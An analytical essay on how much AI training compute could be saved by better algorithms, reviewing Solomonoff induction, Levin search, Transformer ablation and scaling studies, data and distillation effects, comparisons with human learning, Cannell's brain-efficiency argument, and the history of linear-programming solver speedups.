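The best-known ideal for learning from data is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far and predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the programs' predictions. A program of l bits receives a weight of 2^−l, so simpler explanations count for more. The method drops any program that makes a wrong prediction.

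Suppose a computable rule generates the data, and the shortest program for this rule has K bits. Solomonoff induction's total expected loss then exceeds that of a predictor that knew the rule from the start by at most about K bits, however long the data continues. If K is 10 million, the extra loss over the 200 million tokens of a human upbringing averages at most 0.05 bits per token. No computable method can beat Solomonoff induction by more than a fixed number of bits, which depends on the length of that method's program. Changing the programming language shifts these totals by a constant.

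No computer can carry out this procedure exactly, because that would require determining which programs will eventually produce another symbol and which will run forever without producing one. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case. Solomonoff induction therefore describes nearly perfect sample efficiency for a learner with unlimited computation, but it doesn't show how much data a learner with a realistic amount of computation needs.

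Levin search, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, addresses running time instead. It applies to problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains that Levin search runs all possible programs in parallel, giving a program of l bits a share of 2^−l of the total time. It stops when a program produces an answer that passes the check. If the best program is l bits long and takes T steps to find and check an answer, Levin search needs at most 2^l × T steps.

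This makes Levin search optimal up to a constant factor, because 2^l doesn't grow with the size of the problem. But the constant is enormous for any program of realistic length. It is about 10^30 for a 100-bit program and about 10^2400 for one kilobyte of code. Hutter notes that researchers have still used versions of the method successfully on some problems, with care.

Hutter's own algorithm replaces the huge factor with a factor of 5. It searches through mathematical proofs for a program that provably solves the problem and has a provable time limit. It spends most of its time running the fastest program found so far. The search adds a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so a proof of only 1,000 bits could add more than 1e302 steps. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes another version, whose slowdown factor grows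 with the square of the proof's length. *The New AI* points out that large constants of either kind may make universal search infeasible in practice.

These methods also need an exact statement of the problem, and nobody has one for general intelligence. Hutter says that his theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems. Even an exactly specified problem may have no fastest algorithm. Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some problems have an endless series of ever faster algorithms. Hutter avoids this result by considering only programs with proofs.

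To establish a limit on headroom, someone would have to prove that no method can train a generally capable system with less than a certain amount of compute. Nobody has proved a useful lower bound of this kind. A learner must at least read its data, so learning from 200 million tokens takes at least 200 million operations. If the estimate for the brain is right, about 1e24 operations can be enough. The two figures are almost 16 orders of magnitude apart, and no theorem shows where between them the minimum lies.

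A meaningful lower bound would also have to restrict what the training program may contain. Otherwise, someone who already had a trained model's parameters could write a program that copied them into memory. For a model with a trillion parameters, this would take roughly 1e12 operations and no training data, but that count would exclude the computation used to find the parameters. Davidson and Houlden suggest that future AI systems might write knowledge directly into a model instead of having it learn. This raises the same difficulty, because the saving in training compute depends on how much work went into preparing that knowledge.

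## Did past gains come from algorithms, scale or data?

If efficiency had risen 10x a year, the changes between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have to explain a million-fold gain. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho lists only a few obvious changes, which are DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design and its different handling of attention and token positions. He suspects that much of the measured progress came from better training data, and that a few older innovations became more valuable as training runs grew.

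Gundlach and his co-authors tested the idea about scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

### Replacing the parts of a small Transformer

The team began with ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 1.6e15 FLOP. In each ablation, they replaced one modern component with an older version, retuned the learning rate and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

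| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| Position encoding | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44x |
| Normalisation | After each layer | Before each layer | 1.87x |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | under 1.05x |
| Optimiser | SGD | AdamW | 1.87x |

Without the optimiser, the separate gains multiply to about 3.4x. But when the team reversed those four changes together, producing what they call a Retro Transformer, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33. They compare the separate tests to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine. Similarly, the combined gain from an LSTM to a modern Transformer was 6.3x, compared with the 16.7x expected from the separate gains.

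Some innovations were too hard to test in such a small model, so Gundlach and colleagues used other researchers' estimates. They put the gain from mixtures of experts at no more than 2x. An inefficient tokenizer can add 68% to the cost of training, and most common web datasets differ in efficiency by no more than a factor of three. They concluded that their ablations explained less than 10x of the total gain and that the wider literature explained less than another 10x, which left a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

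### Gains that grow with scale

The ablations measured each change at a single model size. The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and found that the two designs improved at different rates with scale.

For each design, the loss above a floor of 1.9 fell as a power of training compute. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so ten times more compute reduced the LSTM's excess loss by 14% and the Transformer's by 19%. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage, measured as the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, grows as C^0.39.

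A likely reason is that the LSTM's running summary stays the same size however much text it covers. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so the later changes to the Transformer saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every size the team tested.

The two gains that Ho reproduces, 6.3x at 1e15 FLOP and 26x at 3e16, imply a similar exponent:

ln(26/6.3) / ln(30) ≈ 0.42

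With an exponent of 0.42, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.6. At 1e23 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude above the first measurement, the advantage would be 6.3 × (10^8)^0.42, or roughly 14,000x. The fitted exponent of 0.39 gives about 8,000x.

Gundlach and colleagues report a total gain of 21,400x at 2e23 FLOP, which they treat as the largest typical training run of 2025. Without the 2x gain from mixtures of experts, the total is 10,700x, close to what the fitted exponent gives at that scale.

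All these figures depend on a very long extrapolation. According to Ho, the largest experiments used about 1e18 FLOP, and those with LSTMs used less than 1e17. The Transformer's curve therefore has to extend five orders of magnitude to reach 1e23. The LSTM's curve has to extend more than ten, because an LSTM that is 14,000 times less efficient would need 1.4e27 FLOP to match it. Even the 26x figure seems to depend partly on extrapolation, since an LSTM would need about 8e17 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 3e16, which is more than any of the LSTM experiments used.

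The team originally estimated a gain of 6,930x for 2012 to 2023, about a third of the 22,000x they wanted to explain. A revised version of the paper lowers the estimate to 3,360x. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, with the measured losses at 1e16 FLOP held fixed, gave totals from 485x to 35,860x. Better settings for the LSTMs could also narrow their gap with Transformers. The team found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas the field has spent years learning to scale Transformers.

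### The Chinchilla correction

The other large gain came from switching from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling. Under the Kaplan rule, parameters grew in proportion to C^0.73, where C is compute, but training tokens grew only in proportion to C^0.27. The table applies both rules at four scales. Its last column uses a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the original Chinchilla scaling law.

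| Training compute | Kaplan rule | Chinchilla rule | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e19 FLOP | 270 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 290 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | almost none |
| 1e21 FLOP | 8 billion parameters, 22 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 58 billion tokens | 1.8x |
| 1e23 FLOP | 220 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 29 billion parameters, 580 billion tokens | 7x |
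| 1e24 FLOP | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 91 billion parameters, 1.8 trillion tokens | 18x |

At 1e19 FLOP the rules recommend nearly the same model, but by 1e23 FLOP the Kaplan rule recommends only a third of a training token per parameter. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the test that changed the field's practice, in which the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, a model trained with the same compute but only a quarter as much text.

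Later researchers traced the Kaplan rule's error partly to the small models it was based on. The LSTM comparison used even smaller models, which is a reason to be cautious about it.

At 2e23 FLOP, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers sized by the Kaplan rule contributes 846x, and the Chinchilla correction contributes nearly 10x. Everything else contributes about 2.6x, so these two changes account for 91% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up.

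### Progress without new inventions

If most of the gain comes from two changes whose benefits grow with scale, a developer can become more efficient relative to an old method just by buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models that all use the same software. The models' efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but the team estimates that it stays at 2x compared with ordinary Transformers.

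Forethought reports that the gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155x instead of 21,400x if training runs had stayed at 1e18 FLOP. Most of the 155x would still have come from replacing the LSTM.

Without more compute, researchers might still have made more progress than this implies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the field may have developed algorithms suited to large training runs because its training runs were growing. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might have looked for different improvements.

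### Evidence from larger experiments

Recent experiments at much higher levels of compute have found other gains that increase with scale. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) started training with a shallow network and made it deeper partway through. This reduced the compute needed, relative to a standard Transformer, by a factor of 1.55 at 1e20 FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2e21 FLOP. The larger run used eight times more compute than any run used to fit their scaling law, and its loss was close to what the law predicted.

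That run used about 1,000 times more compute than the largest run in the LSTM comparison. It makes the general mechanism more credible, but the effect is much weaker. Chen and colleagues expect the saving to reach 2.7x at 1e25 FLOP, so each tenfold increase in compute raises it by only 10–15%. The same increase raises the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 150%.

Their model also matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 from 2020 with about 20 times less compute. Growing the network explains roughly 1.8x of this, which leaves about 11x for everything else that changed in six years, including the data. The Chinchilla correction can't account for much of the 11x, because the GPT-3 model's compute implies it trained on about 24 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 that Chinchilla recommends.

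The gain from mixtures of experts may also be larger than 2x. Forethought cites two studies that found it increases with scale, one estimating 7x at 1e22 FLOP and the other 20x at 1e20. These estimates differ considerably, but replacing 2x with even the lower one would raise the original estimate for 2023 from 6,930x to about 24,000x, which would remove the gap with the 22,000x. However, Gundlach and colleagues note that the better methods for scaling mixtures of experts fall outside the period they studied.

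Larger experiments aren't automatically more reliable. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) notes that when researchers tune every model carefully, differences between designs can almost disappear in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. A new design can therefore look better than it is if its inventors spent less effort tuning the old one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) guards against gains that fade with scale by testing each proposed change on a series of increasingly large models and accepting it only if it reliably saves compute across the series.

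None of these studies repeats the comparison with LSTMs, so the largest single item in the estimate still depends on very small models.

### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025. He says that the two have practically identical designs and training methods but that Qwen3 performs vastly better. He attributes almost all the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks measure.

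Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic data, such as mathematics problems, code and multiple-choice questions written by existing models. Developers also buy material from human experts. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply this material, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers.

He compares Qwen3 to a child prepared since birth for one exam. Llama 2 would probably know more about obscure internet forums from 2008, a subject nobody tests. If he is right, part of the measured efficiency gain applies only to the skills researchers chose to measure.

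Millidge offered this as a judgement from experience and suggested testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data. Patel and a co-author later ran a very similar experiment, described in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, whose creators trained a classifier to select useful text from a much larger collection.

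The pair trained these combinations with up to 1e19 FLOP and scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests. At the largest scale, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12. Making the same switch for the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7, well within the tenfold limit Byrnes gives for the core algorithm.

Multiplying the separate gains from data and recipe gives 44x. When Patel and his co-author changed both together, however, they measured a gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. They describe the two as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add up in test scores don't necessarily multiply in compute, and the joint result suggests considerable overlap.

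Karpathy's nanochat result suggests a similar total. Cost fell 600-fold, and excluding the estimated savings from cheaper hardware and better use of chips leaves about 22x to 40x for data and algorithms together.

The measured gain from data depends on the test. Models trained on The Pile, a large dataset from 2020, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because The Pile's research papers, patents and legal opinions were little help with simple questions in ordinary English. The datasets could rank differently on tests of programming or law. The recipes are also hard to compare fairly because the two researchers tuned little besides the learning rate.

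Both gains could change at larger scale, perhaps in opposite directions. Patel and his co-author think newer recipes may be valuable mainly because they prevent very large training runs from failing, which experiments with small models can't detect. They expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found direct evidence of this. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared the full sample with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. The full sample gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with models of at least 330 million parameters and enough passes through the data. A model with plenty of compute soon learns all it can from a small filtered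 dataset, but can keep learning from the full sample. Even documents with their words in random order eventually helped.

The reversal is still far off for the whole web, though. Mohri and colleagues estimate that an unfiltered collection of 240 trillion tokens may become the best choice at around 1e30 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of a 1e26 run. Filtering should therefore remain useful at present scales, even if it saves a smaller proportion of compute than it did in the small models that Patel and his co-author trained.

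### Compute hidden in the teacher

Distillation and synthetic data can produce much larger apparent savings than filtering. In ordinary training, a model learns only which token came next in the text. In distillation, a larger teacher model gives a smaller student model its estimated probability for every possible next token, so the student learns more from each passage. The teacher can also write synthetic training text.

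Training DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train its teacher, BERT, which is a 33-fold saving for a developer who already has BERT. A developer who had to train BERT first would use 103% of the original compute and get a slightly worse model. If ten students shared one teacher, the compute per student, including a tenth of the teacher's training, would be 13% of the original, a saving of about 7.7x.

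Ho points out that when researchers estimate efficiency trends, they usually count the compute used for a distilled model but not for its teacher. The distilled model then seems to match an old score with far less compute, and they count the difference as better software. The saving is real for anyone who can already use the teacher.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that better techniques, both shared and proprietary, have contributed more to efficient small models than to advances at the frontier. Some of that difference may come from training small models on the outputs of larger "teacher" models, whose compute the data leaves out.

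Distillation can't explain all the rapid progress in the published estimates. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Companies rarely say how they made their training data, so it is hard to know how well those studies succeeded. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, one of its leading models of 2025, from GPT-4.5.

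### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3

The largest gain in the scaling experiments came from the switch to the Transformer, which doesn't help solve Ho's puzzle because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. The table combines the improvements made after GPT-2, using the Chinchilla saving at 1e24 FLOP, somewhat less than DeepSeek-V3's training compute. This assumes that the gains from data and recipes at 1e19 FLOP carry over to that scale.

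| Improvement since GPT-2 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better data and training recipes | 15x | 44x |
| Chinchilla correction | 18x | 18x |
| Mixture of experts | 2x | 20x |
| Product | 540x | about 16,000x |

This gain works out to about 3x to 5x a year, which is close to several published estimates, but it is about 60 to 1,900 times smaller than a million. Synthetic data, distillation and expert-written data could account for part of the gap, since the table includes none of them. The roughly tenfold gain from training models to reason can't, because DeepSeek-V3 isn't a reasoning model. The simplest explanation is that efficiency didn't improve by 10x a year throughout this period.

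The mix of causes has probably changed since then. Ho observes that models improved a lot in the year before his essay although training compute grew little, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. An innovation whose benefit grows with compute brings no further savings while training runs stay the same size. Similarly, to the extent that Anthropic's 2026 models improved without larger training runs, the gains must have come from new algorithms, better data or post-training, but no public experiment has yet separated their effects.

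## Does the comparison with human learning show that computation can be saved?

People learn from far less text than language models do, but this doesn't show that a model could learn with less computation. A learner can get by with less data by doing more computation on each piece of it. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (June 2026), Samuel Knoche argues that most ways of closing the data gap work this way and would take more compute than frontier systems use now.

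Knoche gives several explanations for the gap. People bring prior knowledge to new tasks, and evolution gave them useful drives and instincts. The brain also seems to learn partly from imagined experience. Finally, companies train fairly small models on enormous amounts of text, whereas the brain is large and learns from one lifetime of experience.

### Prior knowledge

A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours already knows how objects move and how other people tend to behave. Knoche compares the driving lessons to fine-tuning, the short extra training that adapts an already trained model to a new task.

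Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much such knowledge helps people play a simple platform game. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, hid which surfaces a player could stand on, made similar objects look different, and turned the game on its side. Most of these changes slowed players substantially. When they hid the main visual cues about objects together, completion time rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many memorised what worked. Most of the changes had little effect on a reinforcement-learning agent playing a smaller version, because it had no prior knowledge to rely on.

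Prior knowledge therefore made players at least ten times faster in this game. The full effect is probably larger, because the players could still see normally and still knew that objects persist when out of sight. But a tenfold slowdown in one game is far smaller than the 50,000-fold or larger gap in language data.

Knoche thinks a child's other senses account for much of the rest. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, each carrying roughly 10 bits a second, and the second eye adds perhaps 20% to the total. Over the waking hours of 12 years, this comes to about 2.4e15 bits. A collection of 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits each, holds 1.6e14 bits, so by this measure the child receives 15 times as much information as the model.

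The choice of unit makes a large difference. Patel allows at most hundreds of billions of tokens for all the senses, but 2.4e15 bits would be 600 trillion tokens at the same 4 bits per token. Knoche accepts that much of what people see is repetitive, and nobody has measured how much of it helps them learn.

In a comment on the essay, Byrnes replied that deafblind people are about as capable as anyone else, except where a missing sense is directly relevant. He estimated from memory that sight and hearing supply more than 99.5% of sensory data. If so, a deafblind child receives at most about 1.2e13 bits in 12 years, a thirteenth of what the text collection contains. Byrnes added that a fair comparison would also count the images used to train models. In the comments, Knoche answered another of his objections but not this one.

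Prior knowledge also doesn't easily explain why models need so many examples after pretraining, as Patel argued in response to the argument from evolution. Knoche points out that a trained model can often learn a new notation from a single example in its input. However, the model normally retains what it learned only while the example stays in the input.

### Imagined experience

Some game-playing systems learn a world model, which predicts what will happen after each possible action. They can then train on predicted outcomes instead of real ones. EfficientZero V2 uses its world model to search ahead before it acts. It also re-examines old experience with its latest model to learn more from the same data.

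Its developers tested it on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of real play on each. On a scale where 1 is the human score, its median score was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43. It beat the human score on 15 games but failed badly on some that require long exploration. On Private Eye it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for a human. Knoche suggests that people do better on such games because they already know what keys, doors and ladders are for.

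Dreamer 4, a larger system, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. It substantially outperformed earlier systems that used 100 times as much data.

These systems need less real experience because they predict many imagined steps and train on them. Knoche therefore infers that a general system of the same kind would need far more computation for each real interaction. Language models don't yet learn this way across many subjects, so the amount of extra computation is unknown.

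Byrnes thinks imagined practice should still count as practice. His example is AlphaZero, which trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if later work showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, he would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learns. A person who imagines a chess game also mostly stops paying attention to the world, so the practice replaces other experience. This makes it harder to explain human learning by a huge hidden supply of imagined data.

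Another reader suggested that the brain might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, which Byrnes found implausible. Even if the reader is right, the simulations would run on the brain's synapses, so any estimate of the brain's total operations already includes them. They could explain the gap in data, but they wouldn't make the brain's learning require more computation than estimated.

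### Larger networks and self-driving cars

Knoche estimates that the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in Anthropic's Claude Mythos. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model 15 times larger would need about a quarter of the data but nearly four times as much training compute. This supports Knoche's view that learning from less data takes more computation, although size explains only a small part of the gap between humans and models.

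Limited memory may matter more for cars. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has almost 5,000 times as many synapses. Knoche thinks this limit forces Tesla to make up for a small network with a lot of driving data.

Byrnes also argued, as described earlier, that no known general algorithm could learn to drive from a person's upbringing and 30 hours of practice. Knoche replied that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could plausibly learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, and put the probability at 60%. The enlarged model would need over 1,000 times more memory than Tesla's current hardware has.

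Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, which is less than a fifth of a teenager's waking life so far but nearly 600 times the 30 hours in Byrnes's example. Knoche also conceded that researchers still lack some ideas for teaching a model to drive the way people learn, and expected those ideas to need more compute of some kind. Byrnes and Knoche therefore agree that something is missing but disagree about how much compute it will take.

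Evolution may have supplied part of it through built-in rewards such as curiosity. Agent57, a system that rewards itself for finding new situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari test. Knoche warns that evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to develop human drives, and that reproducing the more specialised ones would take computation. However, developers would need to do that computation only once and could reuse the result in every later model.

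### The price of saving data in language models

Experiments on language models measure the trade between data and compute more directly. The method that adds the least compute is to repeat the text. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same data work almost as well as fresh text, after which the benefit falls rapidly. Four passes over a quarter of the data take the same compute as one pass over all of it, so repetition saves data but not compute.

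Reducing the data further takes much more compute. In the experiments with 200 million tokens described earlier, Kim and colleagues trained one strongly regularised model with 1.4 billion parameters that matched the standard recipe trained on 2.09 times as much data. Five such models averaged together matched the recipe trained on 3.75 times as much. At 8 passes, the single model took about 1.3e19 FLOP. The group's usual rule for averaged models doubles the number of passes, so the five would take about 1.3e20 FLOP. On that estimate, ten times more compute reduced the data needed by a further factor of only 1.8.

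Averaging helps because separately trained models tend to pick up different patterns in the same text. Running them together takes more computation, since every model has to process every token. Kim and colleagues showed that distillation can avoid most of this extra computation. They trained a single small model on text generated by eight others of the same size, and it kept 83% of the improvement from averaging.

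Q Labs, a research company, runs a contest called the Slowrun that reverses the rules of the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss wins. One version has no limit on compute. Another allows an hour on eight H100s, which is 100 times the compute of a single-pass baseline. In March, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data.

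Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, improved on this by using less computation to produce many models. They raise and lower the learning rate every two passes and save a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. Each new copy learns partly from the text and partly from the previous copy's predictions. They then run a short optimisation on held-out text to set each copy's weight in the final average.

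The table's training compute figures are estimates from the 6 × N × D rule. They include consulting the previous copy and running some layers several times per token. The last column compares this total with the compute needed for one pass over enough fresh text to reach the same loss, assuming a reference model of the same size (1.8 billion parameters). The real reference models had fewer layers, so the true ratios are higher.

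| Method | Passes over 100 million tokens | Data saved | Training compute | Compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | 56 | 10x | 1.7e20 FLOP | at least 16x |
| Eight separate models | 256 | 10x | 4.6e20 FLOP | at least 43x |
| q0 | 256 | 12x | 8.3e20 FLOP | at least 64x |
| q0 | 960 | 12.9x | 3.2e21 FLOP | at least 230x |

At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, training the 256-pass version of q0 would cost about $1,700, while the equivalent run on fresh text would cost at most $27. The best version also averages the predictions of 128 copies for each token, though averaging 16 works almost as well.

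The compute needed rises steeply with the amount of data saved. Four ordinary passes gave a loss of 3.365, almost exactly what the reference achieves with 400 million fresh tokens, so the first factor of four took almost no extra compute. Reaching 10x took at least 16 times the compute of the equivalent run on fresh text, and going from 10x to 12.9x took another 18-fold increase. These methods can't plausibly reach a saving of 50,000x.

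The results support Knoche, but they are weaker evidence than they look because the contest gives no credit for using less compute. Entrants therefore naturally find methods that use a lot of it. Even so, q0 matched the eight separate models with less than half their compute, which suggests that better algorithms can reduce the compute needed to save data.

Some methods save both data and computation. Knoche cites an experiment in which Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on moving grid patterns generated by simple hidden rules before it saw any language. After about 160 million tokens of these patterns, the model learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, a larger gain than from starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Knoche accepts that such gains exist but expects researchers to use up the easy ones, after which saving data will increasingly require extra compute.

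In a second example, Yang and colleagues (2025) used pairs of related documents to train a model to write new documents from old ones, then added its output to the training text. This achieved up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times more original text would have brought, but writing the extra documents required more computation.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern proposes saving much more data and computation by training extremely large networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with much larger adjustments than usual at each step. He thinks this could quickly move a network to a more human-like solution that generalises well. If he is right, large networks could be trained on little data without much computation, which was not the case in the Slowrun.

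Investors are now funding the search for such methods. According to The Decoder, the start-up Flapping Airplanes estimates that people use data 100,000 to a million times more efficiently than current models, while another start-up, Core Automation, is aiming for a 100-fold saving. UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation* reports that Flapping Airplanes also wants its systems to be cheaper to train and use. But TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026) notes that in January the company's co-founder Aidan Smith suspected that models that need less data might be larger and no cheaper to run, giving the human brain as an example.

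### Cannell's argument that the brain is near the limit

Byrnes told Knoche that data efficiency isn't his main reason for expecting training to need little compute. He relies on his estimate of how much computation the brain does. Jacob Cannell starts from nearly the same estimate but concludes that human-level AI needs roughly the compute that companies already use.

As part of his argument, Cannell calculates in *Brain Efficiency* the least energy a brain-like computer could use if, like ordinary chips, it erases information as it works. A synapse performs something like a multiplication with up to 8 bits of precision. Because the signal is noisy, he estimates that each operation takes about 100,000 charged particles with an energy of about 0.1 electronvolts each, or 1.6e-15 joules in total. At 1e14 operations a second, the synapses would need about 0.16 watts. He estimates that the brain's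 wiring needs at least another 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain uses about 10 watts for its computation, so he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit.

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, roughly a million times slower than a chip's clock. Running the brain's circuitry at chip speed would take about 10 million watts. Cannell thinks the brain instead evolved to use its small energy budget for a very large memory that works slowly.

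Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, and that its software falls short of the ideal by a factor of more than 100. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell replies that a million-fold improvement would leave about one electronvolt for each synaptic operation, too little for a conventional computer to perform it reliably. He accepts that reversible computers could in theory use less energy, but expects them to be very large, fragile or otherwise impractical.

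Cannell bases his case about algorithms partly on evolution. Primates, whales and elephants separately evolved large brains with similar designs, and AI researchers then arrived at neural networks too. He takes this as a sign that the main solution has been found and that a dramatically better one is unlikely. He also points to video games, where programmers quickly learned to get nearly everything possible out of each new generation of hardware.

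Cannell estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes 1e23 FLOP if he counts only active synapses, which matches Byrnes's figure. Converting this to the dense arithmetic that GPUs perform raises it to about 1e25. After allowing for differences in memory, he expects human-level AI to need 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 1e26 FLOP. Even for a run that large, his range allows at most about a 100-fold saving, and possibly none.

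Cannell agrees with Knoche that data and compute can substitute for each other. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he estimates that a person thinks at about 10 tokens a second, or 10 billion tokens in a lifetime of learning. A developer could use the same compute to train a brain-sized network for one lifetime or a network 100 times smaller for much longer.

### Objections to Cannell

The physical argument has little bearing on algorithms, and *Brain Efficiency* leaves software efficiency aside. A calculator can perform each multiplication with the minimum possible energy and still waste most of that energy by using a poor method. To show that training can't be done with much less computation, Cannell needs the argument from evolution, which is much less exact.

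Evolution tested many brains, but all of them were made of neurons. Whales and primates have similar brain designs, which suggests that these designs work well for neurons but leaves open whether chips could use something better. Knoche gives the example of backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, which sends precise error signals backwards through every layer. The brain almost certainly doesn't do this. Knoche doubts that the brain's method would work better on a GPU, and the example shows that engineers can use methods that evolution couldn't.

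Yudkowsky argues that some tasks may need far fewer operations on a chip than in the brain, because a chip can perform a billion steps one after another in a second and neurons only about 100. Cannell answers that modern chips get most of their power from doing many operations at once. By his figures, a GPU can do tens or hundreds of thousands of simple operations in the time it takes to do one sequential step, so a sequential method would have to cut the number of operations by more than that factor to finish sooner. This makes Yudkowsky's claim less likely to matter in practice, but doesn't rule out such a method.

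Researchers disagree even about the physics. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) rejects Cannell's conclusion in its title. Davidson and colleagues also assume a much lower minimum energy per operation, and their limit for conventional chips allows about 50,000 times more operations per joule than Cannell's figure for a synapse.

Readers of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* also asked why energy efficiency should hold AI back, since a company could build an artificial brain the size of a factory and power it from the grid. A jet may use more energy per mile than a bird, but it flies faster and carries passengers. Cannell conceded that energy wouldn't tightly limit early human-level AI, though he expected it to become a larger share of the cost. The objection concerns how capable AI could become with more resources, so it doesn't affect his estimate of the compute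 needed to match a person.

His conversion from synaptic operations to GPU arithmetic directly affects that estimate. Byrnes and Cannell both estimate that the brain performs about 1e14 synaptic operations a second, but Cannell converts this to perhaps 1e16 FLOP on a GPU. Most synapses are inactive at any moment, whereas a GPU running an ordinary network calculates every connection at every step. An algorithm that could skip the inactive connections efficiently might recover much of this factor of 100. Mixture-of-experts models already skip some connections, though crudely.

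## How far algorithms have improved in other fields of computing

Researchers have worked on some computing problems for more than half a century. The histories of these fields show how often a technology that experts considered mature later made large gains, and how often progress did stop.

### Linear and integer programming

Linear programming finds the best plan when the goal and the limits are weighted sums, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of each nutrient. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) measured the progress of CPLEX, a commercial solver he helped create. Between 1988 and 2004 the software became about 3,300 times faster on the same hardware, while computers became about 1,600 times faster. Together these gains reduced a two-month calculation to about a second. Bixby used the fastest of three algorithms for each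 test problem, so someone who used only one of them would have gained less.

In the mid-1980s most specialists thought such a gain was impossible. The standard method, the simplex algorithm, was almost 40 years old, and they expected further speedups to come only from faster machines. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a very different method that worked well in practice. It led to a new class of solvers and revived work on the simplex algorithm. Progress stalled only after about twenty years and a 3,300-fold gain. Bixby found essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms between 2004 and 2012.

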